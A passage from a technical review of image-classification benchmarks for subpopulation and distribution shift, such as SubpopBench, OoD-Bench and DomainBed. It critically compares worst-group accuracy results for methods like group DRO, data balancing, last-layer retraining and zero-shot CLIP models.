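| Balanced | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| Spurious correlation | 3 | 1/19 | 1 | 14 |
| Attribute imbalance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| Class imbalance | 3 | 1 | 1/9 | 25 |
| Absent attribute value | 3 | 0/0 | 1 | undefined |

A spurious correlation changes the attribute term, and class imbalance changes the class term. If the training images contain no grass, the attribute term is undefined, and the classifier's prediction depends on how it extrapolates.

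Attribute imbalance fits the scheme less well. Yang and colleagues say it lowers confidence on rare attribute values through the attribute term. But if grass is equally rare for both animals, the numerator and denominator of that term shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1. The harm must then come from having only 100 images of animals on grass to learn from, which the formula doesn't account for because it describes an ideal classifier.

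The core term also varies, because $P(x_{\text{core}})$ depends on the mix of classes, although Yang and colleagues treat the term as the same in training and test. For "camel" in this example, it is 1.5 in the balanced set and 2.5 in the class-imbalanced one. Only the ratio of the core terms between classes stays fixed.

In a sharp photograph, the core ratio might be 10,000, and neither 1/19 nor 1/9 would change the answer. The other two terms therefore matter only when the image is unclear or the network has not learned the core feature well.

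When there are several attributes, the formula multiplies together one term for each, which assumes that the attributes are independent both overall and within each class. Two cues that both correlate with the label cannot be independent overall. In UrbanCars, for example, the background and the roadside object usually match each other because both usually match the car.

### Measuring the shifts in a dataset

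To measure a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use the normalised mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\text{norm } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A) + H(Y)}$$

$H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and $I(A;Y)$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is 0 if the attribute and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the spurious-correlation row of the first table, each variable has an entropy of 1 bit and knowing the attribute removes 0.71 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the score is 0.71.

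They measure imbalance with normalised entropy, which is the entropy divided by its maximum possible value. It equals 1 when all values are equally common and falls as their frequencies become more uneven. For absent attributes, they check whether the test set contains a group that is missing from training.

The table gives the results for the nine image datasets in the study. ImageNetBG is the nine-class version of ImageNet, with test objects pasted onto random backgrounds. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford, respectively, and CXRMultisite combines the two datasets.

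| Dataset | Attribute | Correlation with label | Evenness of attribute | Evenness of classes | Kinds of shift listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Correlation, attribute, class |
| CelebA | Gender | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Correlation, class |
| MetaShift | Indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Correlation |
| CXRMultisite | Hospital | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Correlation, attribute, class |
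| CheXpert | Race and gender | under 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Attribute, class |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race and gender | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute |
| NICO++ | Context | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Attribute, class, absent |
| ImageNetBG | Not recorded | | | 1 | Absent |
| Living17 | Not recorded | | | 1 | Absent |

MetaShift is the only dataset with a spurious correlation and no listed imbalance. Waterbirds has by far the strongest correlation, but its classes and backgrounds are also imbalanced, so a method could improve its score by correcting for the correlation or either imbalance.

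The correlation score can be misleading when a class is rare. CXRMultisite draws 90 per cent of its pneumonia patients from one hospital and 90 per cent of its healthy patients from the other. This split would score 0.53 if the classes were the same size. But only about 1.5 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, so the label is already fairly certain before the hospital is known, and the score is 0.13. Yang and colleagues also point out that the score does not reflect how easily a network can detect the attribute in the image.

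The kinds of shift listed for each dataset do not follow strictly from the numbers. For instance, NICO++ is listed as class-imbalanced with an evenness of 0.98, but MIMIC-CXR, with 0.97, is not.

### The SubpopBench study

Yang and colleagues built the SubpopBench suite around this classification. It contains the nine image datasets, two text datasets and one dataset of clinical notes. They tested 20 methods and trained more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. Using the same procedure throughout makes the scores easier to compare than those from separate papers.

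They tested the methods with attribute labels for both the training and validation sets, for the validation set only, and for neither. Their main results are from the setting with neither, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. There, methods that need groups use classes instead, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst class without information about backgrounds or gender. The test set keeps its attribute labels where they exist, so worst-group accuracy is still measured on the original groups.

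The main results cover 17 methods because the other three cannot run without attribute labels. Two of the 17, Mixup and LISA, have identical scores on every dataset. LISA normally blends images across groups, but without attribute labels it apparently blends random pairs of images, as Mixup does.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM and three of the stronger methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) and classifier retraining (CRT) both train a network with ERM, then retrain only its last layer on balanced data. DFR takes these data from the validation set and CRT from the training set.

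| Dataset | ERM (%) | Group DRO (%) | DFR (%) | CRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
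| Living17 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, but do little for attribute imbalance and nothing for absent attributes. They also tested balancing the data for only one part of the network at a time, grouping the datasets by their dominant kind of shift. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but left it unchanged under attribute imbalance and lowered it by 0.4 under absent attributes. Balancing the data for the earlier layers, which extract the features, raised accuracy by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and slightly lowered it under the other three shifts. The 1.1-point gain, which they call notable, is within the variation between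 runs on many of the datasets.

The gain under class imbalance is expected, since the methods had only class labels to work with. The evidence on spurious correlation is weaker. On MetaShift, the dataset with a spurious correlation and even classes, the best of the 17 methods beat ERM by only 3 points. The gains are larger on Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite, which all have uneven classes as well.

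DFR's 20-point gain on Waterbirds probably comes from group information that Sagawa and colleagues built into the data. They split each class in the validation set evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances all four groups. The CelebA validation set has no such split, and on CelebA DFR does slightly worse than simply sampling the classes equally often (73.7 against 74.1 per cent).

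### What the average hides

Group DRO averages 4.6 points above ERM across the 12 datasets, a total gain of 55 points. CheXpert accounts for 33 of these, and without it the average gain is 2.0 points. CheXpert has almost no correlation between attribute and label, so most of group DRO's lead in the suite is unrelated to shortcuts.

An average over the suite also combines scores that measure different things. Waterbirds has four groups, whereas NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, and its 17,483 test images make about 350 groups of up to 50 images each. The lowest of 350 scores from such small samples will be low partly by chance. Some groups must have fewer than 50 images, because CRT scored exactly 33.3 per cent in every run, which is impossible with 50.

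ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, even for testing, so their worst group is simply their worst class. The finding about absent attributes therefore depends on two datasets without measurable groups and one with hundreds of tiny groups. These scores are only a rough test of the finding, but it may still be right, since reweighting cannot give more weight to images that are missing from the training set.

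Living17 is also an odd fit for the category. It comes from *BREEDS* (2020), which uses ImageNet's hierarchy to train on some subcategories of a class and test on others. The test images show unfamiliar kinds of animals, so the core feature changes as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute is hard to identify in this case.

Later papers do not always use the suite unchanged. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) tests its method on nine of the 12 datasets. Its ERM scores match the originals on eight of them, but on Living17 it reports 48.0 per cent instead of 27.7. Yang and colleagues trained on Living17 from random starting weights, so pretraining may explain the difference.

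### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Some measures improve along with worst-group accuracy, including adjusted accuracy, which weights all groups equally. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds the same relationship in its experiments.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest value for any class. In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One classifier flags 42 of the ill patients and 9 healthy ones, so it finds 42 per cent of the ill, and 82 per cent of the patients it flags are ill. A second classifier, trained on balanced classes, flags 75 of the ill and 225 of the healthy. It is 75 per cent accurate in both groups, but only 25 per cent of the patients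 it flags are ill.

Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but its size depends on how rare the class is. If half the patients were ill, the second classifier's precision would be 75 per cent. Which classifier is better depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, and worst-group accuracy does not account for either harm.

They describe a similar conflict between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and say the two are also negatively correlated. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together.

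### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use two kinds of shift instead of four. They consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, and write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for those at test. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of features that occur in only one of the two. Correlation shift comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of features that occur in both but have a different relationship with the label:

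$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common, and colour disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of training images and 90 per cent of test images. For each colour, the probabilities of the two labels each change by 0.8, so the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is zero.

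In practice the relevant features are unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, then apply the formulas to the features it learns. For these digits they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67, somewhat below the exact value. When they made the test digits blue, a colour almost absent from training, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and a correlation shift of zero.

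Most of the measured datasets show mainly one kind of shift. PACS and the tumour images of Camelyon17 show diversity shift, while the two-colour digits, NICO and a modified CelebA show correlation shift. The method also detected some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later test set whose images look much the same to a person.

They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift. A method gained a point on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost one if it was below it. No method had a positive total under both kinds of shift. Three methods (RSC, MMD and SagNet) beat ERM under diversity shift, but all three did worse than ERM under correlation shift. VREx and group DRO did the opposite.

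This pattern is less firm than it looks. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so SagNet gained a point there by scoring 81.6 per cent against ERM's 81.5. Under correlation shift, VREx and group DRO gained points only on the coloured digits, where they beat ERM by 26.4 and 2.6 percentage points respectively. On CelebA and NICO, neither differed from ERM by more than the error bar. IRM had the best score on the digits (60.2 per cent) but did not clearly beat ERM on either photographic dataset.

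Recent papers still use this division. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates diversity shift to covariate shift, the standard term for a change in the inputs that leaves their relationship with the labels unchanged. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) controls correlation shift and diversity shift independently in the same experiment. It creates correlation shift by adding a coloured square to every training image, and diversity shift by holding out some subclasses for testing. For example, a flower class might contain orchids, poppies and roses in training, and sunflowers and tulips in testing.

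### Controlled and combined shifts

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, start from the way a label's frequency depends on an attribute:

$$p(y) = \sum_a p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$$

A spurious correlation changes $p(y \mid a)$. The other two shifts change $p(a)$. In low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training, and in unseen data shift, they are missing. The classifications correspond roughly as follows.

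| Yang and colleagues | OoD-Bench | Wiles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation |
| Attribute imbalance | Counts as neither shift | Low-data drift |
| Class imbalance | Assumed absent | Low-data drift, if the rare value is a label |
| Absent attribute values | Diversity shift | Unseen data shift |

OoD-Bench measures no shift under attribute imbalance because a rare feature still occurs in both the training and test sets, with the same relationship to the label. Its formulas also assume that each class is equally common in both sets, although Ye and colleagues note that a dataset can be reweighted to meet this condition.

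Wiles and colleagues created each shift by selecting images from six datasets, four of simple objects and two of real images (Camelyon17 and iWildCam). They tested 19 methods, trained more than 85,000 models, and varied the amount of label noise and the number of training images. The same dataset can have any of the three shifts, so differences in results between shifts cannot come from differences in subject, such as birds versus faces, as they can in SubpopBench.

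The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, did best on spurious correlations, and pretraining on ImageNet did best on low-data drift. Results also varied within one kind of shift. Random colour changes were essential on two of the object datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where the colour of stained tissue matters. In one dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. The kind of shift is therefore not enough to determine which method to use, because the difficulty also depends on which attribute is the label.

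The three shifts can also occur together. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combined them by applying each to a different attribute, for example linking background colour to shape while leaving out some object colours. The study tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, with more than 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference.

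Jeon and colleagues also found that methods that help with one shift tend to help with the others, which seems to contradict both SubpopBench and OoD-Bench. The studies tested different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Simple image augmentation did best overall in Jeon and colleagues' study, and it can improve the features a network learns whatever the shift. Most of the methods in SubpopBench rebalance the training data, which can only help if the data are unbalanced in a way the method can detect.

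### Attributes that nobody labelled

All these classifications require knowing which attribute to examine. *On Harmonizing Implicit Subpopulations* deals with datasets whose classes look balanced but contain unlabelled subpopulations of very different sizes. Entropy and mutual information cannot reveal these subpopulations, because both are calculated from attribute labels, which these datasets lack.

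A recorded attribute can also be the wrong one to balance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model used chest drains and heart monitor wires to predict disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

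Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation with digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. Each dataset has a label, a spurious attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$. In the X-rays, for example, the label is fluid around the lungs, $A$ is a pacemaker and $S$ is sex. The spurious attribute matches the label in 95 per cent of training images with one value of $S$ and 80 per cent of those with the other.

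Someone who had recorded only $S$ would find no problem using the measures in SubpopBench, because both classes and both values of $S$ are equally common and $S$ is uncorrelated with the label. ERM was still much less accurate on balanced test data than on validation data with the training correlation. On the X-rays, its accuracy fell from 89.8 to 65.9 per cent.

They then trained 306 models using four methods and up to 15 ways of defining the groups. The table shows accuracy for the two values of $S$, averaged over the datasets and over group DRO and resampling.

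| Groups used in training | Worse of the two $S$ groups (%) | Gap between them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| $S$ | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| $S$ and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| $A$ and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| $A$, $S$ and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |

Grouping by $S$ did not reduce the gap between the $S$ groups, while grouping by $A$ and the label halved it. This is because the share of images in which $A$ matches the label stays between 80 and 95 per cent however the values of $S$ are weighted, but falls to 50 per cent when the four combinations of $A$ and label get equal weight. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data, and this predicted performance well, with absolute correlations of 0.73 to 0.97. The calculation requires knowing $A$, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one.

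Methods that infer the groups are only a partial solution. Joshi and colleagues tested several on a digit dataset with adjustable cues and found that they performed poorly when the spurious correlation was subtle.

### Groups that are too coarse

Even when groups are defined by the right attribute, a group can contain very different images. Alloula and colleagues found that dividing groups more finely made little difference, but most of their finer groups were random halves of the original ones. A random half has the same mix of images as the whole, so it gives a method nothing new to balance. For the online comments, they used real subdivisions, such as mentions of Christianity within mentions of religion, and again saw no significant change.

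*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably. The four groups stayed the same, and the measures in SubpopBench could have stayed the same too. A high score for waterbirds on land may therefore depend on which species are in the test set.

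## How tuning, balancing and pretraining change the scores

A worst-group score also depends on whether the experimenter had group labels for the validation images when choosing a method's settings. Researchers usually train a network many times with different learning rates, penalties and stopping points, and keep the version that does best on the validation set. If they have group labels, they can keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Otherwise they normally choose by average accuracy. Only 182 of CelebA's 19,867 validation images show blond men, so accuracy on those images hardly affects the average.

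### Group labels in training, in validation or nowhere

Group DRO uses the most information, because it needs a group label for every training image. Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) train without group labels, but their best-known scores on CelebA come from settings that researchers chose using validation images with group labels. Someone who has not noticed the spurious attribute has no group labels, so they could not choose settings this way.

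*Just Train Twice* measured how much the validation labels matter. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues include its CelebA results in a table that sorts methods by the labels they need. The methods below all train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss of the highest-loss training images, regardless of their group.

| Method | CelebA, labelled validation set (%) | CelebA, no group labels (%) | Waterbirds, labelled validation set (%) | Waterbirds, no group labels (%) |
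|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 64.4 | 36.1 | 75.9 | 62.0 |
| LfF | 77.2 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 44.1 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 40.6 | 86.7 | 62.5 |

When settings were chosen by average accuracy, LfF lost 53 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA and dropped from second place to last. The reason for such large losses can be seen in JTT, which repeats the images that an early network misclassified. If each appears only once, JTT is the same as ERM. ERM's average accuracy on CelebA is 95.6 per cent and JTT's is 88.0, so choosing by average accuracy favours settings that undo the method. Choosing this way also tends to select weaker penalties and longer training.

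The losses are smaller on Waterbirds. One reason may be that its validation set is balanced, so a plain average already gives the minority groups half the weight.

MaskTune reached 78.0 per cent on CelebA without using group labels in training or tuning, far above the other methods under the same conditions. The same comparison lists ERM at 47.2 per cent, also as a method without group labels. But the same ERM figures appear in *Just Train Twice*, which tuned every method, including ERM, on validation images with group labels. ERM might have scored lower if it had been tuned without those labels.

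### DomainBed and three ways to choose settings

The problem is harder when the test data come from a different environment, because no validation set drawn from the training data resembles them. To study this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed suite, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

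Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the settings in three ways. Training-domain validation picks the network that does best on images held out from the training environments. Leave-one-domain-out validation removes one training environment at a time, trains on the rest and picks the settings that do best on the removed ones. Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on images from the test environment. They call this last method an oracle and do not consider it valid for benchmarking.

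| Result | Training-domain (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Test-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Coloured MNIST, IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Coloured MNIST, group DRO | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| All seven datasets, ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| All seven datasets, best method | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

IRM clearly outperforms ERM on the coloured digits, by 11.7 points, only when the experimenter can look at the test environment. Under the other two rules, its score is within about two points of ERM's.

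These scores are not comparable with those in the original IRM experiment, which tested only on digits with reversed colours. DomainBed averages three tests, and in two of them it holds out an environment where colour usually predicts the label. The two remaining environments then almost cancel the colour cue, so ERM can learn shape. A network that scored 73 per cent in those two tests and 10 per cent on the reversed colours would average 52 per cent, which is ERM's score.

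Leave-one-domain-out validation probably does badly here because it leaves only one environment for training. If the colours in the held-out environment are reversed, a network that has learned its training data well fails there, so the method selects settings under which the network learned little.

No method beat ERM's average across the whole suite by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat earlier published results, for example scoring 85.7 per cent on PACS against an earlier 84.5. This is partly because DomainBed uses a 50-layer ResNet, while most earlier work on PACS used an 18-layer one.

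This result is only limited evidence about shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the coloured digits are the only dataset in the suite where the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mostly changes how the images look, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also recommend that anyone who proposes a method specify how to choose its settings.

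### Balancing the data

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether the specialised methods do better than simply balancing the data. They balanced either the classes or the groups, either by discarding images (subsampling) or by drawing rare ones more often (resampling). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, using a validation set with group labels.

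| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Class resampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Group resampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 |

Group DRO's results are within the error bars of the two simple ways of balancing groups, except on one of the study's two text datasets, where it had a clear advantage. In that dataset, the spurious attribute helps with a small share of the examples.

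The ERM row is the most surprising, because its CelebA score is about twice the 41.1 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM with standard settings. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 85.5 per cent with the original labels, higher than the 80.8 per cent that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues obtained after correcting them. Careful tuning can evidently raise ERM's score as much as correcting the labels appeared to. If a new method beats a poorly tuned ERM network by 20 points, most of that lead may be due to the network's poor tuning.

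Group subsampling cuts Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224 (56 in each of four groups) and CelebA from 162,770 to 5,548. The method still scored 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 85.6 per cent on CelebA. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

When they repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy over all four datasets fell from 80.5 to 65.6 per cent. ERM with a labelled validation set averaged 73.5, so labelling only the small validation set gave higher accuracy than labelling only the training set. The comparison is slightly artificial, since anyone with labelled training images could set some aside for validation, but it shows how much of a published score can come from the selection step.

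Subsampling was also less sensitive to settings. With only weak penalties allowed and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group resampling lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Suppose a waterbird contributes +1 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −1.5. A waterbird on land then scores −0.5, and the network misclassifies it even though it has detected the bird. Reducing the background's weight so that it contributes only −0.2 raises the score to +0.8 without changing any feature.

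Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that, on Waterbirds, a network's score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. They then trained ERM networks on several versions of the dataset and tested them on the usual scenes and on birds on a plain grey background.

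| Training images | Worst group, usual scenes (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned the core feature, or kept it from pretraining, but gave the background too much weight.

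The network in the last row was trained on birds without any scenery, so it cannot have learned the planted correlation. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual scenes was about the same as that of the network trained on the standard 95 per cent pairing. Some of the errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds, or from associations learned in pretraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method that also appears in SubpopBench. They fitted the new last layer on a group-balanced part of the validation set.

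| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

DFR does not need group labels for the training set, but it trains on the validation images. On Waterbirds, these include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. DFR lacks this advantage on CelebA, which has 182 blond men in the validation set and 1,387 in the training set, and it scored slightly below group DRO there.

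Pretraining does not fully explain why the core feature was available. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on versions of the dominoes data that paired a digit with a second digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the digit in the top half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new last layer could still recover the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy. It was less successful with vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than digits. A perfectly reliable and much easier cue can therefore limit how well a network learns the core feature.

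Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical images and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't separate the disease from the cue when one feature mixes them.

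### How much comes from pretraining

If ERM already learns good features, group DRO may improve little beyond the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent for ERM and 90.6 per cent for group DRO. After DFR retrained the last layers, the scores were 91.1 and about 90. The other datasets showed a similar pattern.

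Izmailov and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation images. It reached 88.2 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.9 when they also trained the rest of the network on Waterbirds. For ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, the two figures were 94.0 and 94.3. That version has classes for many of the bird species in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

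This also explains how 224 images could be enough for group subsampling. The pretraining data already included many pictures of pelicans, so the network does not have to learn what one looks like from a handful.

Training on the benchmark mattered slightly more for CelebA, where the best result was 88.3 per cent without it and 92.2 per cent with it. The study's highest DFR scores, 97.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 92.2 per cent on CelebA, both came from a ConvNeXt Large network trained with plain ERM. Even before its last layer was replaced, that network had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9 per cent on Waterbirds.

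If the suspected label errors are real, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93 per cent. The network scored 97.2 per cent, so it has probably learned some of the wrong labels.

### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training on the task. The experimenter writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the phrase whose numerical representation is closest to the image's.

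Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models in this way. The best was a SigLIP model, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2 per cent on CelebA and 86.4 on UrbanCars. The CelebA score matches group DRO's, although nobody trained the model to recognise blond hair in that dataset.

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA, but they had usually been trained on more data too. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network changed. The larger network raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average and lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than network size did on both benchmarks.

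They also attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to better-filtered training data alone. That seems too strong, since the two sets of models they compare also differ in design.

The UrbanCars results vary widely. One family of models scored 82.4, 34.4 and 50.4 per cent at three increasing sizes. The drop could come from a stronger reliance on backgrounds or from the wording of the phrases that describe each class. A zero-shot classifier has no examples for setting the balance between two classes, so a slight bias towards one class's phrases lowers accuracy in every group of the other class. The phrases for country cars mention trucks, jeeps and pickups but not vans, which also belong to that class.

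The older CLIP models score much lower on Waterbirds, and the reported scores vary between papers. *PRISM* (2025) and *SegDebias* (2025) both propose ways to remove bias from CLIP and report scores for unmodified CLIP.

| Source | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM* | 89.3 | 36.4 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
| *SegDebias* | 84.4 | 45.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 |

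The CelebA figures are identical, but the worst-group scores on Waterbirds differ by nine points before either method is applied. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) uses 80 prompt templates and reports an accuracy of 95.1 per cent for a CLIP model the same size as the one in *PRISM*. It also tests two versions of Waterbirds. One SigLIP model scored 93.8 per cent on the first version with prompts that named species, and 81.4 per cent on the second with a single prompt.

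Reported gains from newer corrections are large. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points across four CLIP models. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) improved on the best earlier method by roughly 4 to 14 points, depending on the model. Because starting scores vary this much, a gain is meaningful only if both scores come from the same prompts and images.

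Zero-shot tests also have the problem of choosing settings, because prompts are settings. An experimenter who tries several wordings and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the test images is using the oracle rule from DomainBed. *PRISM* also uses a learning rate ten times higher on Waterbirds than on CelebA, so its settings depend on the benchmark even though CLIP was never trained on it.

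### What a score means without training on the correlation

A high Waterbirds score for a network trained with group DRO means that the network did not learn to depend on the correlation planted in its training data. A zero-shot model was not trained on that correlation, so the same score shows that it can distinguish these birds against these backgrounds, but not whether it would learn to depend on a planted correlation if trained on one.

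A low score is more informative. If CLIP misclassifies waterbirds on land, the 95 per cent pairing in the Waterbirds training set cannot be the reason. The cause may be a natural shortcut learned from web images, where gulls usually appear near water, or it may be the prompts or the edges of the pasted birds. The worst group need not be rare in CLIP's own training data, because the minority groups were defined by their frequencies in the Waterbirds training set.

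Pretraining on the test images could also raise the scores. CelebA's photographs came from the internet, so a collection of billions of web images may contain some of them.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, argue that Waterbirds and CelebA are too easy for multimodal chatbots, because the datasets were designed for classifiers trained on the task. They instead use ordinary photographs to look for the chatbots' weaknesses. A language model proposes up to 32 objects that often accompany a target object, and a detector ranks photographs by how clearly each proposed object appears. They then ask the chatbot whether the target is in the photograph.

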